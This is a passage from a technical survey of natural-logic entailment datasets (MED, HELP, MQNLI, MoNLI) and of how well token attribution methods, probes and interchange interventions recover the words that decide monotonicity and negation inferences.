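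Yanaka and colleagues wanted MED to have natural sentences with many different operators. They took sentences from the Parallel Meaning Bank, a collection with detailed grammatical annotations, and used software to mark phrases as upward or downward. Crowd workers then rewrote a marked phrase in three more specific ways, which produced 15,339 pairs. Following the monotonicity calculus, each pair was labelled as entailment if the phrase was in a downward position and non-entailment if it was in an upward one. Three other workers judged each pair, and the 3,354 pairs for which all three judgments matched the label became candidates. Yanaka and colleagues added reversed copies where the reversal made sense, bringing this part to 4,068 items. The other 1,314 items came from eleven linguistics publications and two older test sets.

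The 5,382 items divide as follows:

| Position of the edit | Entailment | Non-entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Upward | 628 | 1,192 |
| Downward | 2,072 | 1,198 |
| Non-monotone | 15 | 277 |

The first column gives the position of the edited phrase. "Every cook who is not a tall man ran" contains two downward operators, but they cancel at "tall man", so the item counts as upward and the sentence entails "Every cook who is not a man ran".

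The decisive tokens are harder to list for MED than for MoNLI. For example, "Tom hardly ever listens to music" entails "Tom hardly ever listens to rock 'n' roll". The operator, "hardly ever", is two words long and the new phrase, "rock 'n' roll", is three, so the tester has to decide whether an attribution must mark every word of a phrase or only one.

Many edits add words instead of swapping them. "There is a cat on the chair" does not entail "There is a cat sleeping on the chair", and the only decisive token, "sleeping", has no counterpart in the premise. The item's class gives the direction of monotonicity at the edit, but the tester still has to find the operator that caused it.

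*HELP* (Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues, 2019) automates the whole procedure to produce training data. The program takes a sentence from the same source, finds the operator and marks the positions around it. It then replaces a word with a more general or more specific one from WordNet, or deletes a modifier or part of a conjunction. For example, "All kids were dancing on the floor" entails "All foster children were dancing on the floor". The position and the type of edit determine the label, and swapping the two sentences gives a second pair. The dataset has about 36,000 pairs, 21,192 of them in the section for downward inferences.

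HELP's method is attractive for testing attributions because a program that makes the edits could also record the decisive tokens. However, the pairs need cleaning first. When the group checked 500 by hand, 146 were unnatural, including one with the premise "You have no driving happening".

The section names can also mislead. HELP lists the step from "If there's no water, there's no whisky" to "If there's no facility, there's no whisky" under downward inferences. But "if" and "no" each reverse the direction, so "water" is in an upward position, and the step is valid because "facility" is the more general word (WordNet apparently supplied the sense "water supply"). A tester would have to recompute whether each position is upward or downward.

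### Quantifiers that differ between the sentences

In MoNLI, MED and HELP, the edit changes a phrase and leaves the operator as it was. MQNLI also changes the operators. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, generated its sentences from a template with nine slots:

> quantifier – adjective – noun – negation – adverb – verb – quantifier – adjective – noun

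The quantifiers are "some", "every", "no" and "not every", and the negation is "does not". Each of the other slots has 100 possible words. The adjectives, the adverb and the negation are optional. A padding token fills any slot left empty, so every token in the premise lines up with the token in the same slot of the hypothesis.

Two different words in the same slot are always unrelated in meaning, so the task requires no knowledge of vocabulary. The difficulty comes from the operators and from whether a modifier is present. The template allows more than 10²⁶ sentence pairs, each labeled entailment, contradiction or neutral.

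The two papers on the dataset describe the labelling differently. Geiger and colleagues (2019) translated each pair into first-order logic and ran a theorem prover. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a natural-logic algorithm that combines the relations between aligned phrases step by step. The methods appear to agree, since Geiger and colleagues also found in 2019 that a simple learner built on the natural-logic steps could learn the labels perfectly.

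One of the published examples, with its grammar tidied, shows what the items are like:

- **Premise:** "Not every sad baker fairly admits not every odd idea."
- **Hypothesis:** "Some baker does not admit no idea."

The premise means that at least one sad baker fairly admits every odd idea. The hypothesis means that at least one baker admits at least one idea. The labels are based on the assumption that odd ideas exist, so the premise entails the hypothesis.

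We can find the decisive tokens by trying replacements, as before. Each of the five operators, two in the premise and three in the hypothesis, has a replacement that breaks the entailment. For instance, if we change "some" to "every", the hypothesis is about all bakers, but the premise guarantees only one. The words "sad", "fairly" and "odd" are not decisive, because the entailment still holds when we delete them or replace them with other modifiers.

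The entailment does, however, depend on the empty modifier slots in the hypothesis. If we put "angry" before "baker", the entailment fails, since the baker in the premise may be sad without being angry. The same happens with the empty slots before "admit" and "idea".

A correct attribution might therefore put weight on padding tokens, which a human reader would never mark as important. But if the attribution baseline consists of the same padding tokens, integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values will give the input's padding tokens a score of zero, however much the model relies on them.

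A large advantage of MQNLI for testers is that its vocabulary is closed and a program can label any pair, so a computer can try every single replacement and list the decisive tokens without human judgement.

### What earlier models got right

Geiger and colleagues trained four models on SNLI and tested them on MoNLI. They then fine-tuned the models on part of the negated items and tested them on negated items with new swapped words. The figures are percentages of correct labels, and chance is 50%. ESIM is a pre-transformer model designed for NLI, and a BiLSTM reads a sentence word by word in both directions.

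| Model | Without "not" | With "not" | With "not", after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 64.6 | 22.9 | 95.5 |
| BiLSTM | 73.2 | 37.9 | 93.5 |
| ESIM | 86.6 | 39.4 | 96.2 |
| BERT | 94.4 | 2.2 | 90.0 |

BERT's 2.2% means it almost always chose the label that would be correct if "not" were absent. It had little chance to learn otherwise from SNLI, where only 38 examples have a negation in both sentences. Geiger and colleagues also added MultiNLI, a similar dataset with about 18,000 such examples, but the results hardly changed, possibly because few of those examples depend on the direction of a noun swap.

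For the BERT model trained only on SNLI, this regular failure makes the two swapped nouns a better choice of known answer than the full semantic list, because the pair of "not"s seems to make no difference to the label. A single "not" might still matter to the model, for example if it appeared in only one of the two sentences.

Fine-tuning made the full list a reasonable standard for BERT, whose accuracy on SNLI barely changed (from 90.8% to 90.5%). ESIM's accuracy on SNLI fell from 87.9% to 56.9%. Because the fine-tuning used only negated items, a model that reversed the direction in every sentence, with or without "not", would also do well in the last column. To rule this out, the tester should run the fine-tuned model on the items without "not" again.

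The models that Yanaka and colleagues trained on standard data got 45% to 55% of MED items right overall. BERT trained on MultiNLI got 82.7% right in upward positions and 22.8% in downward ones. When they added HELP to the training data, BERT's accuracy fell to 76.0% in upward positions and rose to 70.3% in downward ones.

On the 240 items where two downward operators cancel, accuracy instead fell from 74.2% to 28.7%. The model may have learned to reverse the direction once when a downward operator is present, without counting a second one. If so, a faithful attribution for such an item wouldn't match the semantic list, which includes both operators.

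The models had a different problem with "few". All of them failed on the same 394 items, and 148 of these were downward inferences with "few". When Yanaka and colleagues replaced "few" with "a few", which is upward, or removed it, BERT gave the same answers as before.

The HELP experiments also suggest that practice with quantifiers alone does not teach a model to handle word swaps. They tested models on the downward section of an independent test set and scored them by a correlation from −100 to 100. BERT scored −67.5 when trained on MultiNLI and 29.8 when HELP was added. Adding 500,000 pairs from *Stress-Testing Neural Models of Natural Language Inference with Multiply-Quantified Sentences* (2018), the forerunner of MQNLI, instead raised the score only to −49.3, although that set is more than ten times as large as HELP.

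The training data for MQNLI's hardest split contains only the examples needed to show every step of the natural-logic computation with every input that step can receive. In 2019, four standard networks got 47% to 54% of the test items right. Two networks whose architecture aligns premise and hypothesis reached 80.2% and 90.3%.

Two years later, a BiLSTM reached 46.3% and BERT 88.5%. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT on labelled pairs of phrases as well as whole sentences, and without the phrases it reached only 54.5%. A tester who fine-tunes BERT on whole sentences alone will probably get a model to which the semantic answer doesn't apply.

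### Negation in current language models

Negated MoNLI items were still hard for some models in 2026. In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, Tan and Blanco (2026) trained larger versions of BERT and its successor RoBERTa on SNLI, and both got 6.0% of the negated test items right. Fine-tuning such models directly on negation datasets of this kind brought their accuracy close to 100%.

Tan and Blanco also tested two small Llama 3.2 models on the items without fine-tuning. The 1-billion-parameter model got 43.5% right and the 3-billion-parameter model got 48.5%. Tan and Blanco's MoNLI figures are all multiples of 0.5%, which fits a test set of 200 items, and with so few items neither result is clearly different from guessing. A model that guesses is less useful for testing attribution methods than BERT trained on SNLI, which makes predictable errors.

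Somewhat larger models can handle plain negation well. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) gave models statements such as "John did not visit PlaceA" and asked whether "John visited PlaceA" was true, false or impossible to determine. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, was almost always right. Three of the seven models they tested scored above 85% on all three tests. The other four scored below 60% when the statement and the claim were about different events.

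In their third test, Doan and colleagues put two irrelevant statements next to the relevant one, and Qwen3-8B still got 98.9% right. Adding or removing "not" in the relevant statement shifted the model's preference between "true" and "false" 37 times as much as doing so in an irrelevant one. This design offers a check that MoNLI lacks, because some copies of "not" should get a high score and others a score near zero. It doesn't test monotonicity, because it never replaces a word with a more general or more specific one.

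Success on one form of negation does not guarantee success on another:

- Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested recent open and closed models on questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" In 37% to 71% of cases, the models repeated the answer they had given to the question without "not".
- *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy when the same negation is a prefix such as "un-" and when it is the word "not".

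A tester should therefore measure accuracy on the exact type of item used for the attributions.

A wrong answer also doesn't prove that "not" had no effect inside the model. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that open models have components that process negation correctly, but that attention in later layers promotes a simpler shortcut. Disabling those later attention modules sharply raised accuracy on questions with negation.

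Most of these results come from small open models, so they are weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026. But attribution studies tend to use the same kind of model, because gradient-based methods need access to a model's weights.

### Shortcuts the datasets leave open

The four datasets make different compromises:

| | MoNLI | MED | HELP | MQNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | natural | mostly natural | often unnatural | artificial |
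| Downward operators | "not" | many kinds, including verbs, adverbs and conditionals | determiners, negation, "without", conditionals | "every", "no", "not every", "does not" |
| Can operators differ between premise and hypothesis? | no | not by design | not by design | yes |
| Needs knowledge of word meanings | always | often | often | no |
| Listing decisive tokens | automatic | by hand or with a parser | automatic after corrections | automatic |

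The third row matters for occlusion, which can give both copies of a repeated "not" a score of zero. In MQNLI, the quantifiers in matching slots often differ, so neither can substitute for the other.

High accuracy is weaker evidence when a shortcut also leads to the right label, and MED has such a shortcut. A model that answered "entailment" in every downward position and "non-entailment" everywhere else, without comparing the edited phrases, would get 2,072 + 1,192 + 277 = 3,541 items right, or 65.8%. That is better than every model Yanaka and colleagues trained on standard data alone, and only about six points below BERT trained with HELP (71.6%). An attribution method applied to a model with this shortcut would be right to mark the operators rather than the swapped words.

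The shortcut arose because the crowd workers only made phrases more specific, and reversed copies only partly restored the balance. A tester can remove the shortcut by sampling equal numbers of each label within each type of position. The non-monotone items can't be balanced this way, since only 15 of them are entailments, all produced by replacing a word with a synonym.

Yanaka and colleagues also checked whether a model could answer from the hypothesis alone. BERT trained only on MultiNLI hypotheses got 24.4% of MED right, or 41.1% when HELP was added to the training data. Both scores are below the 50.4% from always answering "entailment". This rules out hypothesis-only cues learned from MultiNLI and HELP, but a model trained on MED itself might find others.

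MoNLI's labels are perfectly balanced, yet it also seems to contain some artefact. After fine-tuning, a BERT network with no pretraining correctly labelled 62.3% of the held-out negated items, even though it had no information that flowers are plants. Geiger and colleagues take this as a sign of statistical regularities in the data. Memorised word pairs can't explain the result, since the test set used new pairs.

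In MQNLI, the premise and hypothesis together contain an even number of negative operators ("no", "not every" and "does not") when the premise entails the hypothesis, and an odd number when the two contradict each other. The baker example has four. A model could therefore tell entailment from contradiction by counting these operators, without working out what any of them applies to, though it would need something else to recognise neutral pairs.

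### Operators without an agreed answer

All these labels rest on the assumption that semanticists agree on what each operator does, but *Selection Shapes the Boundary* (Choi, 2026) points out that they disagree about "many" and "only".

"Many", like "few", can refer to a number or a proportion. On the cardinal reading, "Many poodles bark" entails "Many dogs bark", because every barking poodle is a barking dog. On the proportional reading, the entailment fails. If all ten poodles bark but the other thousand dogs are silent, then a large proportion of poodles bark, but only about 1% of dogs do.

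The reading of "many" affects which tokens are decisive as well as the label. If we replace "many" with "some", the label is entailment. This changes the label on the proportional reading, so "many" is decisive there, but not on the cardinal reading, where the label was already entailment. Whether an attribution is right to give "many" a high score depends on which semanticist's reading the tester adopts.

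"Only" raises a different problem. Suppose only Maria bought flowers. It follows that nobody else bought roses, but Maria may have bought tulips instead of roses, so "Only Maria bought roses" doesn't strictly follow. The semanticist Kai von Fintel proposed a weaker notion, Strawson entailment, which considers only situations where the conclusion's presuppositions are true. "Only Maria bought roses" presupposes that Maria bought roses. If she did, the conclusion follows, and the position of "flowers" is downward in this weaker sense.

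The definition of entailment again changes which tokens are decisive. "Maria bought flowers" does not entail "Maria bought roses", so deleting "only" turns a Strawson entailment into a non-entailment, which makes "only" decisive. On the strict definition, the label is non-entailment with or without "only", so the word is not decisive.

The disagreement shows up in practical tools. MED lists "many" as upward in both positions, but *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026) uses a tagger that treats "many" and "only" as non-monotone, which conflicts with some of MED's upward items. Even one person may not apply the same analysis throughout. Choi labeled "only" as downward four times and upward three times when classifying 200 sentences by hand for *Selection Shapes the Boundary*.

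Some positions have the same monotonicity on every reading. "Many dogs bark" entails "Many dogs make a noise" whether "many" refers to a number or a share, and the position of "bark" after "few dogs" is downward either way. One of the "few" items that every model got wrong on MED has the premise "Few of the books had typical or marginal readers". The edit comes after the verb, so the dispute over "few" does not affect the correct label. A tester can keep "many" and "few" by using only edits in the verb phrase. For "only", the dispute concerns the verb phrase, so it is safer to leave those items out.

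## Attribution scores on natural-logic inferences

Only one published experiment appears to have checked an attribution method's scores against an answer taken from natural logic. In a short analysis in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger and colleagues applied integrated gradients to their BERT model trained on MQNLI. The model was accurate enough for the semantic answer to be a fair standard.

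### Integrated gradients on MQNLI

The experiment used items whose premise and hypothesis differ at only one aligned position. In "Every sleepy cat meows" and "Every hungry cat meows", only the adjectives differ (this corrects the paper's own example, in which the quantifiers differ too). The pair is neutral, but if the adjectives were the same, the sentences would be identical and the label would be entailment. Geiger and colleagues therefore expected the differing position to contribute more to the output than the others.

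For each item, the researchers compared the score at the position where the sentences differ with the score at a randomly chosen position where they match. The differing positions had positive scores on average, and the two sets of scores differed significantly (Wilcoxon signed-rank test, p < 0.00001). This test ranks the differences within items by absolute size and checks whether the positive and negative ranks roughly balance, as expected by chance.

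The result rules out chance, but it only weakly supports the semantic answer. With enough items, even a slight difference gives a tiny p-value, so we can't infer from the p-value how often the differing position had the higher score. Much simpler rules lead to the same prediction. A model that answered "neutral" whenever two aligned words differed would depend on the differing position at least as much as one that follows natural logic.

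The experiment also didn't test whether operators such as "every" get high scores. "Every baker eats some bread" entails "Every sad baker eats some bread", and the two sentences differ only in the adjective slot, which is empty in the premise. The entailment depends on "every", since it fails if we change "every" to "some" in both sentences. But "every" is in a matching position, so by the experiment's criterion it should score lower. The paper's reason for expecting a high score at the differing position doesn't fit this item either, because the label is still entailment if we add "sad" to the premise.

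Padding may have contributed to the result. A differing position contains a real word in at least one of the two sentences, while a matching position may contain only padding in both. If integrated gradients tend to give higher scores to real words than to padding, the differing positions would score higher for that reason alone. A tester could rule this out by choosing matching positions that also contain real words.

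The scores are for representations at BERT's first layer, because in later layers they concentrate on the classification token, a special token at the start of the input. BERT's label depends only on that token's final representation, so every other token scores exactly zero in the last layer, however much the model relied on it earlier. For the same item, the same method can highlight an adjective in one layer and the classification token, which has no meaning of its own, in another.

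The attribution baseline in the paper's formula is a vector of zeros. This avoids the problem with a baseline made of padding tokens, but a classifier may still favour one label when every vector is zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), the original paper on integrated gradients, recommends a baseline that carries no signal and for which the model's output is close to zero. Anyone who repeats the experiment should therefore first check the classifier's output on the zero baseline.

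### Equal scores for different roles

A second example from Geiger and colleagues concerns how much a correct score can express. They describe a small network that adds four numbers. One hidden unit adds the first two, another adds the last two, and the output is the sum of the two units. For the input (3, 4, 5, 2), both hidden units have the value 7 and the output is 14.

With a baseline of zero, the integrated-gradients score of a hidden unit is its value multiplied by the average gradient of the output with respect to that unit. The output rises by 1 whenever either unit rises by 1, so the gradient is always 1 and each unit scores 7 × 1 = 7.

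The two units nevertheless add different pairs of inputs. If we change the first input from 3 to 6, the first unit rises to 10 and the second stays at 7. Neither the units' scores nor the inputs' scores show which inputs each unit adds. The input scores are 3, 4, 5 and 2, and they would be the same if the network instead added 3 to 5 and 4 to 2.

Geiger and colleagues say this is not a flaw in integrated gradients. A score of 7 correctly measures how much each unit contributed. The limitation is that each unit gets only one number, so two models could combine the words differently and still get identical scores. This matters for entailment because natural logic combines parts in a certain order, such as an adjective with its noun and then the noun phrase with its quantifier.

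### A model with natural-logic steps

An alternative is to build a model that explains its answers in steps, and then check the steps. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2022) did this in *Neuro-symbolic Natural Logic with Introspective Revision for Natural Language Inference*, using a model that combines a neural network with a fixed logical procedure.

The model splits the hypothesis into phrases. For each phrase, a network based on GPT-2, a language model that processes text from left to right, predicts how the corresponding part of the premise relates to it. The network chooses among five relations, reduced from MacCartney and Manning's seven. A separate parser then adjusts each relation for the operators around the phrase, and a fixed table combines the adjusted relations one by one into a label.

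Suppose the premise is "The child does not love sports" and the hypothesis is "The kid doesn't like table-tennis". "The child" is equivalent to "the kid", and "does not love" is treated as equivalent to "doesn't like". "Sports" is more general than "table-tennis", so the relation between them is reverse entailment, but "not" turns it into forward entailment. Combining the three relations shows that the premise entails the hypothesis.

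Training rewarded the model for reaching the correct label. Wrong steps can also lead to a correct label, so Feng and colleagues added a procedure that revised the steps using word relations from WordNet. After training on SNLI, the model labelled 87.8% of MoNLI items correctly, compared with 53.0% for BERT. On MED, the figures were 66.7% and 45.9%.

To check the steps, they used Natural Logic 2-hop, a dataset that requires two natural-logic steps and includes the correct intermediate results:

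| Model | Correct labels | Correct intermediate results |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 62.2% | 52% |
| Without the revision procedure | 53.3% | 43% |
| Earlier natural-logic network (2020) | 60.1% | 44% |

The earlier network was only about two points behind on labels but eight points behind on intermediate results. Label accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a model's steps are correct. Even the full model got almost half of its steps wrong.

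The results were much worse when Feng and colleagues replaced GPT-2 with BERT, which reads the whole input at once. Only 28% of the intermediate results were correct. In 82% of the cases they examined by hand, this version reached its final answer at the first phrase and assigned later phrases relations that left the answer unchanged. In one example, the premise mentions a fountain and the hypothesis is "A biker rides next to the ocean". The contradiction should appear at "the ocean", but the BERT version assigned it to the first phrase and treated the rest as equivalent.

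This weakens Feng and colleagues' argument that, because the steps determine the label, such explanations are faithful by design. The steps also determine the label in the BERT version, yet they attribute the contradiction to the wrong words. Attributions computed on BERT's hidden layers have the same problem, because the representation at one word can contain information about any other word. The model also provides no evidence on whether a network's own use of "not" would appear in its token scores, since the parser handles the operators.

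### Preferences for certain kinds of words

An attribution method may favour certain kinds of words regardless of what the model does. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) looked for such preferences in NLI in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*. They trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on e-SNLI and examined the four highest-scoring tokens in each of 9,842 test pairs. They applied six methods: the plain gradient, integrated gradients, a version of each multiplied by the input, LIME, and Partition SHAP, which approximates Shapley values. The multiplied version of integrated gradients corresponds to the formula given earlier.

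The methods formed two groups. The first was gradient times input and both versions of integrated gradients, for which about 10% of the top-four tokens were punctuation. The second was the plain gradient, LIME and Partition SHAP, whose preferences were close to those of the people who had marked important words in e-SNLI. Kamp and colleagues counted the human markings as part of this second group and compared the two groups on stop words (very common words such as "the"), punctuation and parts of speech. Of the 36 comparisons between groups, 25 showed a significant difference, while no comparison within a group did. Six of the other 11 involved the multiplied version of integrated gradients, which falls between the groups.

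The difference was clearest in phrases made of a determiner and a noun, such as "the ships". The plain gradient ranked the noun among its top four tokens in 1,951 of 1,963 such phrases. In 899 of those 1,951, gradient times input ranked the determiner among its top four. Usually each method picked only one of the two words.

All six methods explained the same model on the same sentences, so these differences must come from the methods. It is harder to say which method is wrong. Kamp and colleagues argue that the model is very unlikely to use punctuation as a cue, because both sentences normally end in a full stop whatever the label. But a full stop could matter without predicting the label, for instance if the model gathers information from the rest of the sentence at that token.

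Quantifiers such as "every", "no" and "some" are determiners, so a preference of this kind could distort a test based on monotonicity. Suppose the premise is "No dogs chased the cat" and the hypothesis is "No poodles chased the cat". The decisive tokens are both copies of "no", "dogs" and "poodles". Now imagine two methods that never consult the model, one ranking all determiners first and the other ranking all nouns first. Their top-k precision depends on which tokens the tester puts in the known answer:

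| Known answer | Determiners first | Nouns first | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both copies of "no", "dogs", "poodles" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Both copies of "no" | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 |
| "dogs", "poodles" | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Where words of the same class tie, the figures are averages over all ways of breaking the tie. On the full list, both methods beat chance using no information about the model. If the tester cares only about operators, the determiner method looks good and the noun method looks useless. The determiner method would get the same 0.50 even for a model that ignored "no" completely.

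MQNLI makes it possible to control for a fixed preference for determiners by comparing the same quantifier's score in two items. In the step from "Every baker eats some bread" to "Every sad baker eats some bread", the label depends on the first word of each sentence. If the premise instead begins "Every angry baker", the pair is neutral, and it stays neutral whichever quantifier replaces "every" in both sentences. A fixed preference would raise the score of "every" equally in both items, so it would drop out of the difference. The tester should explain the same output in both cases, such as the model's score for entailment, because otherwise the change of label could affect the comparison.

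The preferences may also change with the task. In the e-SNLI experiment, about 40% of the top tokens for integrated gradients were stop words, compared with 10% in an earlier study of question answering. A tester therefore can't assume that a correction measured on one dataset will work on another.

### Preferences for certain positions

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) tried to separate the attribution methods' own biases from the demands of a task. They trained models on strings of 20 tokens with random labels, so there was nothing to learn. One dataset used only "table", "the" and full stops, another used full stops and commas, and in the third every string contained the same punctuation marks in a different order. They trained BERT and ModernBERT ten times each on every dataset, with different random seeds, and applied the same six methods as in the 2024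 study.

No word or position could predict the labels, so the highest-scoring token should have been equally likely to appear anywhere in the string. Kamp and colleagues measured how far each method departed from this with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. These are the results for position:

| Strings | Model | Plain gradient | Other five methods |
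|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the", full stops | BERT | 0.39 | 0.15–0.19 |
| "table", "the", full stops | ModernBERT | 0.24 | 0.07–0.22 |
| Full stops and commas | BERT | 0.53 | 0.11–0.37 |
| Full stops and commas | ModernBERT | 0.66 | 0.07–0.36 |
| Shuffled punctuation | BERT | 0.44 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Shuffled punctuation | ModernBERT | 0.05 | 0.03–0.10 |

The plain gradient had the strongest position preference in five of the six rows. For ModernBERT on full stops and commas, it strongly favoured the start of the string. Preferences for particular words depended on the model as well as the method. On the strings with "table" and "the", the plain gradient's distance from an even distribution over words was 0.04 for BERT and 0.30 for ModernBERT.

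These results also count against judging attribution methods by how well they agree with one another. In 2024, Kamp and colleagues cautiously suggested that gradient times input and integrated gradients might be less faithful than other methods because they agreed so little with them. The plain gradient was among the methods that agreed more in their study, but it differed most from the others in the random-label experiments, so which method is the outlier depends on the data and the model.

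A position preference is not necessarily an error. Even when a model is trained on random labels, its output may be more sensitive to early tokens than to late ones, and a faithful method should then favour early tokens. The disagreements between methods show only that they don't all measure the model's sensitivity in the same way.

The usual perturbation measures didn't reveal the problem. On the shuffled punctuation, sufficiency and comprehensiveness were both 0.00 for the plain gradient, and several other methods scored almost the same. The models had learned nothing useful, so their predictions hardly changed whichever token the tester removed.

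Position preferences were weaker in a task the models had learned. Kamp and colleagues combined three sentences into one text, either all with causal statements or all without, and included every order of the three. Both models classified these texts almost perfectly. If attributions follow the strongest causal cue, each position should contain the top token a third of the time. BERT's attributions leaned slightly towards the last sentence, particularly in texts without causal statements. ModernBERT's distance from an even spread was only 0.01 to 0.03 on those texts, and ranged from 0.01 for LIME to 0.11 for Partition SHAP on causal texts.

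This is encouraging for entailment tests, which should use accurate models anyway. But the experiment measured position only by sentence, and a method could still favour certain places within a sentence. In MQNLI, the premise always begins with the subject quantifier, so a preference for early tokens would look like sensitivity to operators.

A tester could move the quantifier by adding the same opening phrase to both sentences. "Near the shore, no dogs run" still entails "Near the shore, no small dogs run". However, the model may be less accurate on the changed sentences. On a set of monotonicity items with new combinations of quantifiers and word changes, adding such phrases to the test items lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 61.5% for the model of Feng and colleagues, and from 69.2% to 49.3% for BERT. If accuracy drops this far, the semantic answer no longer applies to the model, and the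 tester would have to include such phrases in the training data.

### Other studies of negation

A few other studies have measured attribution scores for negation, but not in entailment. *The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* (2025) used gradient-based attribution on models that match chest X-rays with text. For a prompt that negated pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), the negation token scored 0.107 in the original model, and 0.112 and 0.127 in two versions trained to handle negation better. The paper interprets the rise as improved understanding. The changes are small, though, and we can't derive from semantics how large the score should be. A stronger test would compare the negation token's scores in prompts where it affects the correct match with its scores in prompts where it doesn't.

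Attention weights have been tested against a more definite known answer, the scope of a negation. The review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a study of whether the words within that scope attend to the word that expresses the negation. Several of BERT's attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, matched the correct scope better than a rule based on fixed distances. These heads therefore track a grammatical relation, but that relation may not affect an entailment label.

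Negative prefixes are hard to test because the known answer may not correspond to any token. In *Revisiting subword tokenization*, Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues (2024) found that the tokenizers of GPT-2 and GPT-4 divide "anticlinal" into "antic", "l" and "inal", so "anti-" gets no score of its own. Even the best tokenizers they tested isolated the negative prefix or suffix in at most about 75% of words. Hyphenating the word, as in "un-intended", often solved the problem, and it also made the models better at recognising the negation.

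Zhou and colleagues gave models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", with and without the "not". Llama-3.1-8B preferred the correct answer for only 50.5% of the negated prompts. But adding "not" moved its preference in the right direction in 97.4% of cases, though not always far enough to change the answer. A high attribution score for "not" can therefore be faithful even when the model's answer is wrong. The list of tokens that are semantically decisive may fit such a model better than its accuracy suggests, provided the tester explains the difference between the two answers' scores and not just the final choice.

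Zhou and colleagues also found that attention carries information about "not" to the position of the negated word, where the model begins to build a representation of the whole phrase. An attribution computed in the middle layers might therefore credit "amphibian" with information that came from "not". This is another reason to compute scores on the input tokens when the known answer is a list of words.

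Other studies change the input or the model directly instead of scoring tokens. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) traces much of that model's handling of negation to layers four to six. *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Neural NLI Models* (2023) is closer to the entailment task. It measures how monotonicity and the relation between the swapped words each affect a model's prediction. Its items follow the label table given earlier, so they would also work for testing attribution scores.

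## Probes and interventions tested against a natural-logic algorithm

Accuracy alone can't show whether a model reaches its labels by the steps the theory describes, so researchers have looked inside NLI models with two main tools. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as which of two words is more general, from a model's internal representations. In an interchange intervention, researchers replace one of those representations with the one the model formed on another input and see how the output changes.

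### One interchange, step by step

For the comparison, we need a version of the theory whose intermediate results we can change. For MoNLI, Geiger and colleagues use the short algorithm described earlier, which finds the lexical relation between the swapped words and reverses it if "not" is present. Let $r$ be $+1$ if the hypothesis has the more general word and $-1$ if it has the more specific one. Let $q$ be $-1$ if the sentences contain "not" and $+1$ if they don't. The algorithm outputs $rq$, where $+1$ means entailment and $-1$ means neutral.

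Because finding $r$ is a separate step, we can also work out what should happen if $r$ changes and everything else stays the same. If we take $r$ from one item (the source) and run the rest of the algorithm on another (the base), the output is

$$r(\text{source}) \times q(\text{base}).$$

The base is the plants example, whose premise contains "not holding plants" and whose hypothesis contains "not holding flowers". Here $r = -1$ and $q = -1$, so the output is $+1$, entailment. The source has the premise "The man is walking pugs" and the hypothesis "The man is walking dogs". Its values are $r = +1$ and $q = +1$, so its output is also entailment. Replacing the base's $r$ with the source's changes the base's output to $(+1)(-1) = -1$, neutral.

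To run the same experiment on BERT, we give it the source and save its vector for "dogs" at, say, the third layer. We then give it the base, replace the third-layer vector for "flowers" with the saved one, and run the remaining layers. If the saved vector encodes the lexical relation and the later layers use it, BERT's output should switch from entailment to neutral. If the vector encodes only the final label, the output would not change, since both items are entailments. A source that goes from "trees" to "elms" has the same $r$ as the base, so its vector should not change the label.

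### Information that the model doesn't use

Geiger and colleagues first probed the BERT model they had fine-tuned on negated MoNLI items. For each of three tokens (the two swapped words and the classification token) in each of BERT's 12 layers (36 locations in total), they trained one small linear probe to predict the lexical relation and another to predict the algorithm's output. A probe can succeed by memorising its training items, so they also trained identical probes on random labels and checked that these did much worse.

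The probes for the lexical relation succeeded at 34 of the 36 locations and failed only at the classification token in the first two layers. The probes for the output succeeded at 32 and failed at the classification token in the first four layers. In layers three and four, the classification token therefore seems to hold the relation but not yet the output, which matches the order in which the algorithm computes them. At the swapped words, however, both sets of probes succeeded from the first layer on, so there is no sign of an order there.

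Success at nearly every location says little about which location BERT uses. In their later paper on MQNLI, Geiger and colleagues construct a tiny network that makes the problem plain. It receives three numbers, $i$, $j$ and $k$, and has three hidden units:

| Hidden unit | Value | Value for the input (1, 2, 3) | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $i + j$ | 3 | 0 |
| Second | $i + j + k$ | 6 | 1 |
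| Third | $k$ | 3 | 0 |

The output ignores the first unit, but a probe would read $i + j$ from it perfectly, so we might wrongly conclude that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third. We can catch this mistake with an interchange. For the input (4, 5, 6), the first unit is 9. If we put this 9 into the run on (1, 2, 3), an algorithm that adds in two steps would give 9 + 3 = 12, but the network still gives 6. Integrated gradients would also get this case right, giving the first unit a score of zero because the output doesn't change with it.

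### Seven million interchanges on MoNLI

Trying every interchange at all 36 locations would have taken almost 300 million runs, so Geiger and colleagues sampled some interchanges at each location and picked the most promising location, the layer-three vector for the hypothesis's swapped word. There they ran an interchange for every ordered pair of MoNLI's 2,678 items, about 7 million in total.

BERT did not match the algorithm on the whole dataset, so the researchers searched for parts of it where the match was perfect. They linked two items if the interchange gave the algorithm's output in both directions, then looked for groups in which every item was linked to every other. A simple search found separate groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 items, a total of 245, or about 9% of MoNLI.

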